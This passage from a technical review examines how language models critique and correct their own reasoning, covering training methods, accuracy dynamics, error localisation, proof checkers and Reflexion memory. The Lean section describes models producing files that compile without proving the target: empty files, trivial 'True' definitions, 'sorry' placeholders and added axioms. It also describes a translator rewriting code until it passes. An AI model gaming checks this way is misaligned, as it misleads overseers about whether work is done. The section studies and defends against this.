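2. If none is right, the model revises each solution with its critique in the prompt.
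3. The software keeps $k$ of the revisions, choosing right ones where it can, and adds them to the original group.
4. The model updates on the combined group, with advantages measured from the combined average.

The best ratio was seven original solutions to one revision. If all seven originals are wrong and the revision is right, the average score is 1/8. The revision gets an advantage of 7/8 and each original gets −1/8, so the model gets a strong training signal from a problem that would give it none under ordinary GRPO.

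Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t r_t^{(i)}\hat{A}^{(i)} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_t \rho_t^{(j)}\hat{A}^{(j)}\right]$$

The first part covers the original solutions, and $r_t$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The second part covers the revisions, with a different weight:

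$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$ after the question $q$ and the earlier part of the revision. The critique and the failed solution don't appear in this formula, so the model learns to write the corrected solution from the question alone. The weight also strengthens the training signal for unfamiliar steps. Compared with using the probability itself, it makes the signal about eight times as strong for a token with a 1% probability and a tenth as strong for a token with a 90% probability.

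The finished model therefore answers new problems without a critic. The training scores can come from known answers, though the design also allows them to come from the critic's own verdict. The results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 4,000 problems were as follows.

| Benchmark | Scores only | Scores and "incorrect" | Scores and step-by-step critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 77.8% |
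| Minerva Math | 34.9% | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.9% | 41.0% | 42.4% |
| AMC 2023 (40 problems) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Step-by-step critiques raised the average by 6.6 points, but most of that gain came from solving nine more problems on AMC 2023, a school competition. On the three larger benchmarks, the average gain was only 1.3 points.

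An ablation that adds the parts of the method one at a time suggests that the weighting matters as much as the critiques. Over eight benchmarks, three of them outside mathematics, the average was 42.7% with scores only. Adding one randomly chosen revision raised it to 43.3%, preferring right revisions raised it to 44.0%, and the special weight raised it to 47.1%. With the full method but only the word "incorrect" as feedback, the average was 44.6%, so the content of the critiques accounts for a little over half of the total gain. More detailed critiques, three times as long, lowered the average to 46.0%.

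Training with critiques may not require a stronger critic. When Qwen3-8B critiqued its own solutions during training, it scored 60.0% on AIME 2024 and 46.7% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. With ordinary GRPO training, it scored 53.3% and 43.3%. These results support self-critique as a training method, but they don't show that a stored critique would help the model on a new problem, because the model answered the test problems without critiques.

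### Rewarding reflections that lead somewhere

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" without changing anything important. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, published in January, call this superficial reflection. They measure it with the Effective Reflection Ratio (ERR), the share of all reflections that occur in solutions with a right answer:

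$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Accuracy}(y_i)\,R(y_i)}{\sum_i R(y_i)}$$

$R(y_i)$ is the number of reflection words in solution $y_i$, and accuracy is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If one correct solution contains four reflection words and two wrong ones contain eight each, the ratio is 4/20, or 0.2.

The name overstates what the ratio measures, because the formula counts every reflection in a right solution as effective, even one that did nothing. If right and wrong solutions contained equally many reflections on average, the ratio would equal the model's accuracy, so a lower ratio means that wrong solutions contained more. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 55.6% on AIME 2024 but a ratio of only 0.26, so its wrong solutions contained, on average, about 3.6 times as many reflection words as its right ones. Harder problems may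 need more checking, but much of that checking failed to produce a right answer.

The first of the paper's two training methods is self-critique fine-tuning. The model solves problems, critiques its own solutions, and trains on those critiques that reach the known correct answer, whether or not the original solution was right. The method doesn't use a stronger model.

The second method, Reinforcement Learning with Effective Reflection Rewards (RLERR), continues from there. GPT-4o scores the reflections in each solution from 0 to 10. A reflection that confirms a wrong step or rejects a right one scores at most 2. Reflections that find the error, repair it or verify the result in a different way score high. The model also gets a reward for a correct final answer. In a test on a smaller model, training with either reward alone reached about 42% to 44% on AIME 2024, and training with both peaked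 near 49%.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model when it answered new problems by itself. Self-distillation is a control in which the model trained on an equal amount of its own correct solutions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | ERR on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 39.4% | 91.9% | 0.26 |
| Self-distillation | 57.9% | 40.2% | 89.8% | 0.25 |
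| Self-critique fine-tuning | 60.2% | 45.4% | 92.4% | 0.38 |
| RLERR | 63.1% | 48.1% | 92.2% | 0.50 |

Practising critique improved the model's problem-solving more than practising right solutions did. Wrong solutions contained 3.6 times as many reflection words as right ones before fine-tuning, 2.5 times as many after it, and 1.7 times as many after RLERR. Higher accuracy only partly explains this change. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained little from self-critique. It improved by 2.9 points on AIME 2024, slightly less than with self-distillation, and lost 0.4 points on AIME 2025.

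Wang and colleagues also tested the trained model as a critic at answer time. A different model had solved 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. After one round of correction by the untrained critic, 6 were right. With self-critique fine-tuning of the critic, 10 were right. With RLERR, 15 were right, because nine wrong answers were corrected and only one right answer was made wrong.

That is a large improvement, but the critic may have been solving the problems from scratch. The untrained model averaged 55.6% on these problems when it worked alone, or nearly 17 of the 30. With another model's mostly wrong solutions in its prompt, it got only 6 right. Even after RLERR, it did worse as a critic (50%) than alone (63.1%). With one run on 30 problems, the gap after RLERR could be chance, but the larger gap before training is hard to attribute to chance. These results suggest that a faulty solution in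 the prompt can make a capable model less accurate, and that training reduces this effect.

### Training on recoveries without a critique

A newer method may make the written critique unnecessary. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) cut a model's failed solutions off halfway and had the model continue each one five times. They then trained the model on only the continuations that reached the known answer. The failed first half stayed in the prompt, but the model got no reward for reproducing it, so it learned to recover from a bad start without learning to produce one.

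Recovery practice raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 30.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025. Training on an equal number of the model's own complete, correct solutions gave 54.3% and 34.7%, so recovery practice did better by 2.4 and 2.8 points. With the 14-billion-parameter version, it did better by 0.3 and 2.0 points.

Some of these "recoveries" may not have involved an error, since a solution can start correctly and go wrong only in its second half. A later cut should make the prompt more likely to contain an error. Cutting at three quarters of the length gave 60.0% on AIME 2024, better than the halfway cut, but 35.8% on AIME 2025, which was worse.

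These gains can't be reliably compared with those from self-critique fine-tuning, even though both methods started from the same model. Chen and colleagues measured that model at 30.0% on AIME 2025 before training, while Wang and colleagues measured it at 39.4%. That difference is larger than the gain from either method, so only an experiment that trains and tests both in the same way could show whether writing out the critique adds anything.

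## Can a model tell that its own answer is wrong?

Reflection can raise accuracy only if the loop retries wrong answers and leaves right ones alone. Reflexion does this perfectly when it has an answer key. Otherwise, something else has to judge the answers, and the simplest choice is the model that wrote them. Whether a model can judge its own answers is the first point of disagreement between supporters and critics of reflection.

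### Taking the answer key away

Huang and colleagues tested whether models from 2023 could tell that their own answers were wrong. They had the models solve GSM8K problems, review their answers and answer again, both with and without oracle labels. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 test problems and the other models on samples of 200.

| Model | First answer | With oracle labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
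|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | not tested | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 solved about 110 more problems when it had labels marking its answers right or wrong, and about 16 fewer when it didn't. Also without labels, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers to 178, and Llama 2 lost two fifths of its score.

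GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the problems (coincidentally also its final accuracy). When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Two of their examples show how similar a good review and a bad one can look. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 removed the four absent guests, then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice. Its review identified the error and corrected 9 bags to 12. In the other problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day at four for $5, and the model correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. Its review again began by reporting a mistake, in almost the same words,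 although it hadn't made one.

The prompt may have encouraged GPT-3.5 to report errors, since it told the model to find problems with its answer. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. When the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, accuracy fell by only half a point, or one problem. Llama 2's accuracy still fell to 41.5% after two rounds. So a leading prompt explains part of the drop, but no wording raised either model's accuracy above that of its first answers.

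An unclear first prompt can also make self-correction look better than it is. In an earlier test of Self-Refine, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 listed concepts. It covered 44% of them in its first draft and 67% after revising, but the first prompt hadn't clearly told it to use every concept. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, a newer version of the model covered 81.8% in its first draft, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The task isn't mathematical, but the same flaw could affect any experiment whose review prompt explains the problem better than the original prompt.

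They also tested whether several copies of a model could catch errors that one copy missed. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered every GSM8K problem, then read one another's answers and revised their own, for two rounds. The comparison was a majority vote over the same number of answers, without discussion. With a single answer per problem, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7%.

| Answers generated per problem | Debate | Majority vote |
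|---|---|---|
| 3 | no debate yet | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

With nine answers, voting scored 5.2 points higher than debate, a difference of nearly 70 problems. The second round of debate did not improve the score, while adding three more answers to the vote raised it by 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues regard debate as another way of choosing among answers, in which the models make the choice instead of a vote count. On this evidence, counting votes works better, and it doesn't require any copy of the model to recognise a mistake.

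### When another round of revision helps

The accuracy formula for a loop without labels explains much of this pattern. With correction rate $c$ and breakage rate $b$, one round of revision changes accuracy from $a$ to

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)c$$

Revision helps when it gains more than it loses, so when $(1-a)c$ is greater than $ab$. The two are equal at the resting point, which we find by setting $a' = a$:

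$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+b}$$

If the rates stay the same, each round multiplies the distance from this point by $1-b-c$. After $t$ rounds, accuracy is

$$a_t = a^* + (1-b-c)^t\,(a_0 - a^*)$$

If $b + c < 1$, a model that starts below its resting point improves with every round, and one that starts above it gets worse.

The *Self-Contrast* counts from Zhang and colleagues supply real numbers: on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 corrected 48 of 317 wrong answers and broke 52 right ones. If these counts cover the full test set of 1,319 problems, then 1,002 first answers were right, and

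$$c = \frac{48}{317} \approx 15.1\%, \qquad b = \frac{52}{1002} \approx 5.2\%, \qquad a^* \approx 74.5\%$$

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.7%, having started slightly above the level at which corrections and new errors would balance. The model corrected wrong answers at almost three times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, but it started with about three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

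This puts strong models at a disadvantage. A model with 95.5% accuracy has 21 right answers for every wrong one, so its accuracy rises only if the correction rate is more than 21 times the breakage rate. With GPT-3.5's rates, such a model would fall to 91.2% after one round and 87.8% after two. GPT-4 started at 95.5% and scored 91.5% and 89.0%. Its rates may have been quite different from GPT-3.5's, and 200 problems is a small sample. Still, its steeper fall doesn't show that it was a worse judge of its own work than GPT-3.5, because it started with more right answers that could be changed to wrong ones.

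With an oracle label, $b$ is zero, so each round multiplies the share of wrong answers by $1-c$:

$$1 - a_t = (1-c)^t\,(1-a_0)$$

With labels, accuracy can't fall, however bad the reflections are. GPT-3.5's error rate fell from 24.1% to 15.7% over two rounds with labels, so it corrected about 19% of its remaining errors per round. Plain retries with labels would also raise accuracy, so this improvement alone isn't evidence that the reflections helped.

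A high correction rate is by itself weak evidence that a model can tell when it is wrong, since a model that revises more freely may also change more right answers to wrong ones. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compares training methods on six models and finds that some produce frequent corrections but lower final accuracy. The more accurate models corrected themselves less often, and mostly on harder problems.

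### Where constant rates break down

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula and tested it on eight models and eight benchmarks, including GSM8K. They measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. They also set Llama-3's starting accuracy at values from 0% to 100% by choosing which answers it would revise, and its accuracy moved towards the same level each time.

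However, their set-up suited the formula because every round presented much the same task. The prompt asked the question again, and the model saw only its latest answer. In Reflexion, the reflective memory changes from trial to trial. If the notes improve, $c$ should rise, and if they repeat a misconception, $c$ should fall, so a single pair of rates can't describe either case.

Problems also differ in difficulty. If an answer key keeps the model from changing right answers, and each of the 317 wrong answers has a 15.1% chance of correction in each round, about 61 errors remain after ten rounds. If instead half the errors have a 30.2% chance and the other half have none, the expected result of the first round is the same, but about 163 errors remain after ten. The formula predicts that accuracy with an oracle label eventually reaches 100%, but this is true only if the model has some chance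 of solving every problem.

Whether a model can correct itself also depends on the kind of error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models over three rounds of correction. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors by the third round and a Claude model 61%, while a DeepSeek model corrected about 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of the DeepSeek model's. The paper argues that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, in how they set up a problem or reason about it, and that rereading seldom fixes those. Three models are too few to establish this, but if the explanation is right, the correction rate will tend to fall as models improve, while more right answers will be at risk of being changed to wrong ones.

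### Finding an error and repairing it

The correction rate reflects a model's combined ability to notice that its answer is wrong, find the faulty step and write a better one. With an answer key, the model doesn't have to notice the error itself, but it still has to find and correct the faulty step.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, for five tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, matching brackets and multistep arithmetic. Only the last is mathematical. Non-experts marked the first wrong step in most of the solutions and agreed with each other almost perfectly. Software did most of the marking for the bracket task.

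The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of solutions. On arithmetic, where solutions averaged only five steps, its best score was 44%. Checking each step separately tended to find more errors but also produced more false alarms on error-free solutions. The correction and breakage rates show the same trade-off.

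To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the error. The software deleted the wrong step and everything after it, sampled replacements until one differed from the deleted step, and let the model finish. As a control, they repeated this from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers made right, true location | Wrong answers made right, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
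| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |

Giving the model the true location of the error, rather than a random one, roughly doubled the number of repairs, and more than tripled it on the bracket task. On most tasks it also turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. In arithmetic, the true location spoiled none of the 45 solutions with right answers, while the random location spoiled four. This is good evidence that finding the error was a bottleneck.

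The title overstates the arithmetic results, though. Of 255 wrong arithmetic answers, PaLM 2 corrected 46 when given the error's true location and 27 when given a random one, so more than 200 stayed wrong even when it restarted at the right step. The repair was also only a fresh attempt at one step, without the explanation of the error that a reflection is supposed to add.

Tyen and colleagues mixed true error locations with false ones and found that the gains from correction began to exceed the losses on most tasks once 60% to 70% of the locations were right. In 2023, GPT-4 located errors less accurately than that. A smaller model that they trained to find errors was more accurate than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but on arithmetic the improvement was only from 22% to 26%.

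They also noted that the benefit depends on the model's initial accuracy. With the rates for shuffled objects, a model at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one at 99% would fall to 92.8%. Even a correct error location can do harm when most answers are already right, because some solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and restarting them could produce a wrong one.

### How often reasoning models change their answers

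*First Try Matters* measured how much reasoning models gain from checking their own answers, using 3,427 solutions from each of eight models. A language model marked each place where a solution reached a candidate answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer.

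The second figure is less damning than it sounds, because it is a share of all reflections, including the many that followed an already correct answer and so had nothing to correct. A fairer measure compares the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer.

| Model | Average of five benchmarks | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% → 64.4% | 33.8% → 35.4% | 85.2% → 90.8% |
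| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% → 84.7% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 92.2% → 97.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% → 82.4% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 90.9% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% → 90.6% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 95.2% → 98.4% |

Later checks raised the average accuracy of each of the eight models by 1.4 to 3.5 points, whereas in 2023 reviewing lowered accuracy. These models seem to have learned not to change correct answers.

How much the checks recover depends greatly on the benchmark. On MATH500, the net gain equals about 30% to 67% of the wrong first answers, while on AIME 2025 it is 10% or less for every model. One reading is that the checks catch slips on easier problems but seldom correct a solution to a hard one. However, the MATH500 figure may be too high. Human raters agreed with about 94% of the marked candidates, so perhaps 6% were not really answers. That share is large compared with the 5% to 16% of first candidates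 that were wrong on MATH500, so some of the apparent corrections may be intermediate results that the software mistook for answers.

The checks use 17% to 48% of the tokens, but they have some benefit. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens and its score fell by 3.8 points.

They also tried to teach models to correct themselves by training them on solutions with different amounts of reflection. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions with one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. In another experiment, they varied the share of training examples in which a wrong answer was followed by a right one, from none to all. The models' chance of correcting a wrong answer stayed at around 4% to 6%. Showing models successful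 corrections did not teach them to make corrections, at least when they were trained to imitate complete solutions.

Models make many checks before they have an answer to confirm. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang et al., 2026) studied these checks in four reasoning models, using GPT-5 to classify each step. In a closer analysis of Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an intermediate result, and the rest reconsidered the approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found nothing to correct.

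This may not be a failure, because most intermediate results are right and a good check should confirm them. A recheck that finds an error one time in ten could be well worth doing. Long and colleagues did not measure how many wrong steps the rechecks approved, which we would need to know to judge them. They did show that many rechecks are unnecessary. Their software looked up whether similar checks had found errors in the past and prompted the model to move on if they rarely had, which cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

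### Checklists that find nothing

In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026), who was not part of the 2023 study, tested whether requiring a model to check its work leads to better checks. The tests used Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, two large models without the special training of reasoning models. After every three steps, the prompt required the model to go through a checklist: the state of the problem, consistency with earlier steps, unsupported assumptions, direction, and what to do next. Each model tried ten problems from each of six areas, of which only AIME was devoted to mathematics.

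The checklist changed the answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of Llama's. Of the 100 Qwen checklists Huang examined, 90 were formulaic, reporting no contradictions or unsupported assumptions before continuing. The AIME checklists were somewhat better, with 14 of 20 formulaic and five that raised a real issue or changed course. But neither model solved any of its ten AIME problems with the checklist, whereas Qwen solved one and Llama two when they answered directly. Part of the harm came from runs that got stuck verifying the same answer repeatedly until they ran out of space.

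Ten problems are too few to show that checklists lower accuracy on AIME, but they do show that a model can fill in a form about its assumptions without examining them. The models also weren't told whether their answers were correct, as they would be in Reflexion with an answer key. When Huang ran Reflexion itself, with feedback on up to three trials, the two models averaged 19.2% over 300 problems in the six areas, compared with 15.0% for a single attempt.

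Huang tried 24 ways of having a model verify answers, including votes, code and a second model as judge. The verifiers accepted between 76% and 98% of the wrong answers. Accuracy rose clearly only when a program did the work instead of a model judging it.

In one AIME problem, every repeating decimal of the form 0.abcdabcd… is written as a fraction in lowest terms, and the answer is the last three digits of the number of different numerators. Each decimal is a whole number divided by 9999. Qwen counted only the numbers that share no factor with 9999, got 6,000, and so answered 0. This misses fractions such as 99/101, whose numerator shares factors with 9999. Self-Refine left the answer at 0 after three rounds of review. When Qwen instead wrote three short programs to list all the fractions, two printed the right answer, 392, and a vote chose it.

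### Proof checkers as evaluators

A proof checker tests the reasoning itself. In Lean, a language for formal mathematics, the model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. It needs no answer key, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. Lean also reports where a proof fails, which is hard for models to identify.

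Lean is an attractive evaluator for a loop like Reflexion's. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes systems that put Lean's error messages into the next prompt, and notes that this can be substantially more efficient than sampling new proofs independently. As with an oracle label, the loop stops at the first valid proof, so later trials can't replace it with a wrong one.

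But Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, and someone has to make sure that this statement matches the original problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the danger with a theorem from calculus, that a continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) attains its maximum. A faithful version requires the set $K$ to be non-empty and claims that

$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K : f(y) \le f(x)$$

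In words, one point $x$ is at least as high as every other. If the translation leaves out the word "non-empty", the claim is false, because an empty set has no points. A loop would then reject every proof, and the model would reflect on faults in its proofs when the fault was in the statement. If the translation swaps the two quantifiers, the claim becomes that for every $y$ there is some $x$ at least as high, which is trivially true because $x$ can be $y$. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the loop would report success even though the model had not proved the original theorem.

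Translations seem to be unfaithful most often when the original step is wrong, which is when a check matters most. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translated students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the system had corrected the student's error. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean can't compile such a line, so the model translating it kept changing the code until it compiled, which removed the mistake. In a Reflexion loop, the checker could likewise approve a corrected translation of a solution that was still wrong.

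A file can also pass in cruder ways. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists files that compiled without proving what they should. One was empty, another defined the key concept as "True", another left out the theorem, and another proved only one direction of an equivalence. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof and still lets a file compile.

Simple rules catch many of these. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) accepts a proof only if every required theorem is present, the file compiles, no "sorry" remains, and the model hasn't added axioms or used similar tricks. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) recommends approving the target statements before the work begins and running the checks where the model can't interfere with them.

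*ProofVMM* (2026) reports that an automatic translation of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, changed the original paper's assumptions about derivatives. It also cites a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether a translation has kept its meaning, so people, or models that can make mistakes, still have to compare the translation with the original.

Lean is therefore most reliable when a trusted formal statement already exists and the model only has to prove it. GSM8K and AIME problems are written in ordinary language, so the model can misread a problem before it starts the proof.

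## Does the stored reflection keep the error alive, or is the problem too hard?

A Reflexion loop may fail on the same problem trial after trial, even when an answer key or a proof checker shows that its answers are wrong. Critics blame the stored reflections, which they expect to carry a misconception from one trial into the next. The other explanation is that the model can't solve the problem, with or without the reflections. If the reflections are the cause, deleting them would help and have no downside, but a model that lacks the ability needs outside help or more training.

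### Why later trials succeed less often

Reflexion runs tend to improve quickly and then level off. This pattern alone doesn't show that bad reflections are the cause, because success rates fall from trial to trial even without memory of earlier attempts. The easier problems are solved first and leave the loop, so later trials are left with the harder ones.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set, and a 5% chance for each problem in the other half. Attempts are independent, and the loop retries only unsolved problems.

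| Trial | Share of easier problems among those left | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 34.5% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 10.7% |

The success rate falls by more than half in four trials, though the model is no worse at any single problem. In general, if the chance of success varies between problems with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the success rate after one failure drops by

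$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

Here the mean is 0.275 and the variance is about 0.051, which gives the 7-point drop between the first two trials. The drop would be zero only if every problem were equally hard.

The success rate can also fall when reflections help. If they raised the model's chance of solving the easier problems from 50% to 60% in the second trial, the success rate would be 24.0%, which is higher than the 20.5% without memory but still lower than in the first trial.

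The same pattern appears in real data from *DecompGym*, where models wrote code for optimisation problems. By Cheng and colleagues' counts, models with reflections repaired 79% of their failures on the first retry, but only 40% of later retries succeeded. Without reflections, the success rate fell from 56% to 27%. Both rates roughly halved, and bad reflections can't explain the fall in the runs that had none.

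To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to retry the same problems from the same failed attempts, with and without the reflections. If the reflections make the model repeat an error, it should do better without them. If a problem is too hard, the model should fail either way. Each condition needs several runs, because a single success or failure may be luck.

### When the stored notes stop changing

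In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) give the most direct evidence for misleading memory. They describe a failure called memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false account of its task and keeps acting on it, even though every trial begins with the correct task description. They looked for it in logs from the public Reflexion repository, where GPT-3.5 had attempted 134 ALFWorld household tasks with up to 15 trials each.

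Their main measure is the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR), the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections} - 1}$$

Two reflections count as near copies if a text-comparison program scores their similarity at 0.85 or higher. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near copies of earlier ones, the near-copy rate is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call the memory "frozen" when this rate is 0.5 or more.

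Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memory. The agent took an average of 7.6 trials to solve these, compared with 1.5 for the others. The rate correlated strongly with the number of trials (0.81).

Hard tasks would produce this correlation even if the reflections did no harm. The measure also rises with the number of reflections, because each new reflection has more earlier ones it could match. Suppose any two reflections have a 20% chance of matching, independently of the rest. The expected rate is then 0.20 for a task with two reflections and 0.55 for a task with eight, which is enough to count as frozen.

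Dixit and colleagues then searched the reflections for the object each task was about. None of the 121 reflections on the 16 frozen tasks named it. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections wrongly described the task as involving a tomato and a microwave.

However, the definition treats a reflection as confabulated whenever it omits the object's name. "I should check the drawers before leaving the room" would count, though nothing in it is false. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection that names the mug but gives the wrong reason for the failure would not count.

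A count of zero is also surprising because the paper's figures show that the agent eventually solved all 16 tasks. If its notes described other objects, the agent probably mostly ignored the notes. The analysis may also have paired some logs with the wrong task names. The same count for the other 34 tasks would help settle this.

To test whether memory caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with a limit of ten trials and erased the memory before every trial. The agent solved two tasks in one trial each, whereas the original runs had taken seven and eight trials. It failed on the other 14, which the paper attributes to a lack of ability.

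That conclusion conflicts with the original logs. With its memory intact, the agent had solved those 14 tasks after 2 to 14 trials, ten of them within the new limit of ten trials. The summary row of the paper's table lists none of the 16 tasks as solved by the original loop, which contradicts the entries above it. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that memory helped far more often than it hurt. But the rerun may have differed from the original in other ways, such as the version of GPT-3.5, and only a new run with memory under the rerun's conditions could rule that out.

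The two faster solutions are also weak evidence. The first trial in the original runs had no memory either, and it failed on both tasks, so a single success in a rerun could be chance.

Dixit and colleagues also tried to improve the reflections. In one version, the agent had to quote the step that failed, give its cause and write a new plan. In another, a program searched the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and added them to the reflection prompt. They also ran ordinary Reflexion with a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini.

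| Condition | Tasks solved, of 16 | Reflections naming the right object | Average RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory erased | 2 | none written | none written |
| Structured reflection | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Extracted failure signals | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary Reflexion | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

The extra task that the agent solved with the extracted signals was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. In its first three trials, the agent had followed a search plan for a different room. After the program reported which action had no effect, the agent looked for another lamp and found one.

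The rise from 0% to 86% is partly due to the new prompt, which repeated the task description and asked the model to name exact objects. Naming the right object also did little to help solve the tasks. GPT-4o-mini named it in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two tasks.

Dixit and colleagues believe that binary feedback is the underlying cause, since it doesn't show the agent which step failed. They report frozen memory in 82% of the WebShop cases they examined and 46% of the HotPotQA cases, compared with 17% on HumanEval, where the agent saw which unit test had failed. But the HotPotQA 46% is the share of questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, and the 0.059 listed as the average repetition rate is how often a wrong answer became right from one trial to the next. These figures show that the agent kept failing, but not that it kept writing the same reflection.

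On HumanEval, extracting the failed test lowered the average repetition rate on four frozen problems from 0.59 to 0.44. But with this change, the agent solved two of the four before it wrote any reflection, and the rate on the other two rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The number of problems solved stayed at two.

None of these tasks is mathematical. The concern still applies to mathematics, because a Reflexion loop with an answer key gives the same kind of binary feedback, but the measures are not easy to apply there. A reflection on a mathematics problem can use all the right names and numbers and still repeat the false step. In the earlier example of a 20% rise and a 20% cut, the second and third reflections would have passed a test that only looked for the word "price".

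### Withholding the reflections

Bai and colleagues came closer to the right test, also outside mathematics. On ALFWorld and HotPotQA, they started every condition from the same first attempts and varied how often the agent saw its stored reflections. In the intermediate conditions, the agent wrote a reflection after each failure but saw the stored ones only some of the time.

On ALFWorld, the agent did best when the software withheld the reflections a quarter of the time. It solved 81.3% of the tasks within six trials, compared with 76.1% when it always saw the reflections and 74.6% when it never did. The last two figures are close, but with its reflections the agent solved 15 tasks that it failed without them, and failed 13 that it solved without them.

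Chance could account for some of the 15 tasks that reflections appeared to rescue and the 13 they appeared to spoil, because two runs without any memory would also differ on some tasks. Only repeated runs could show how many tasks differ by chance. The five conditions combined support a more secure conclusion, that most of the failures remaining in any one run were within the agent's ability. At least one condition solved 49 of the 58 tasks that the agent had failed at first, while the best single condition solved 33.

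The results on HotPotQA were the opposite. Of the 64 questions that the agent had failed at first, it solved only 18 across all five conditions combined, and 14 in the best single condition. Neither reflecting nor starting afresh solved the other 46.

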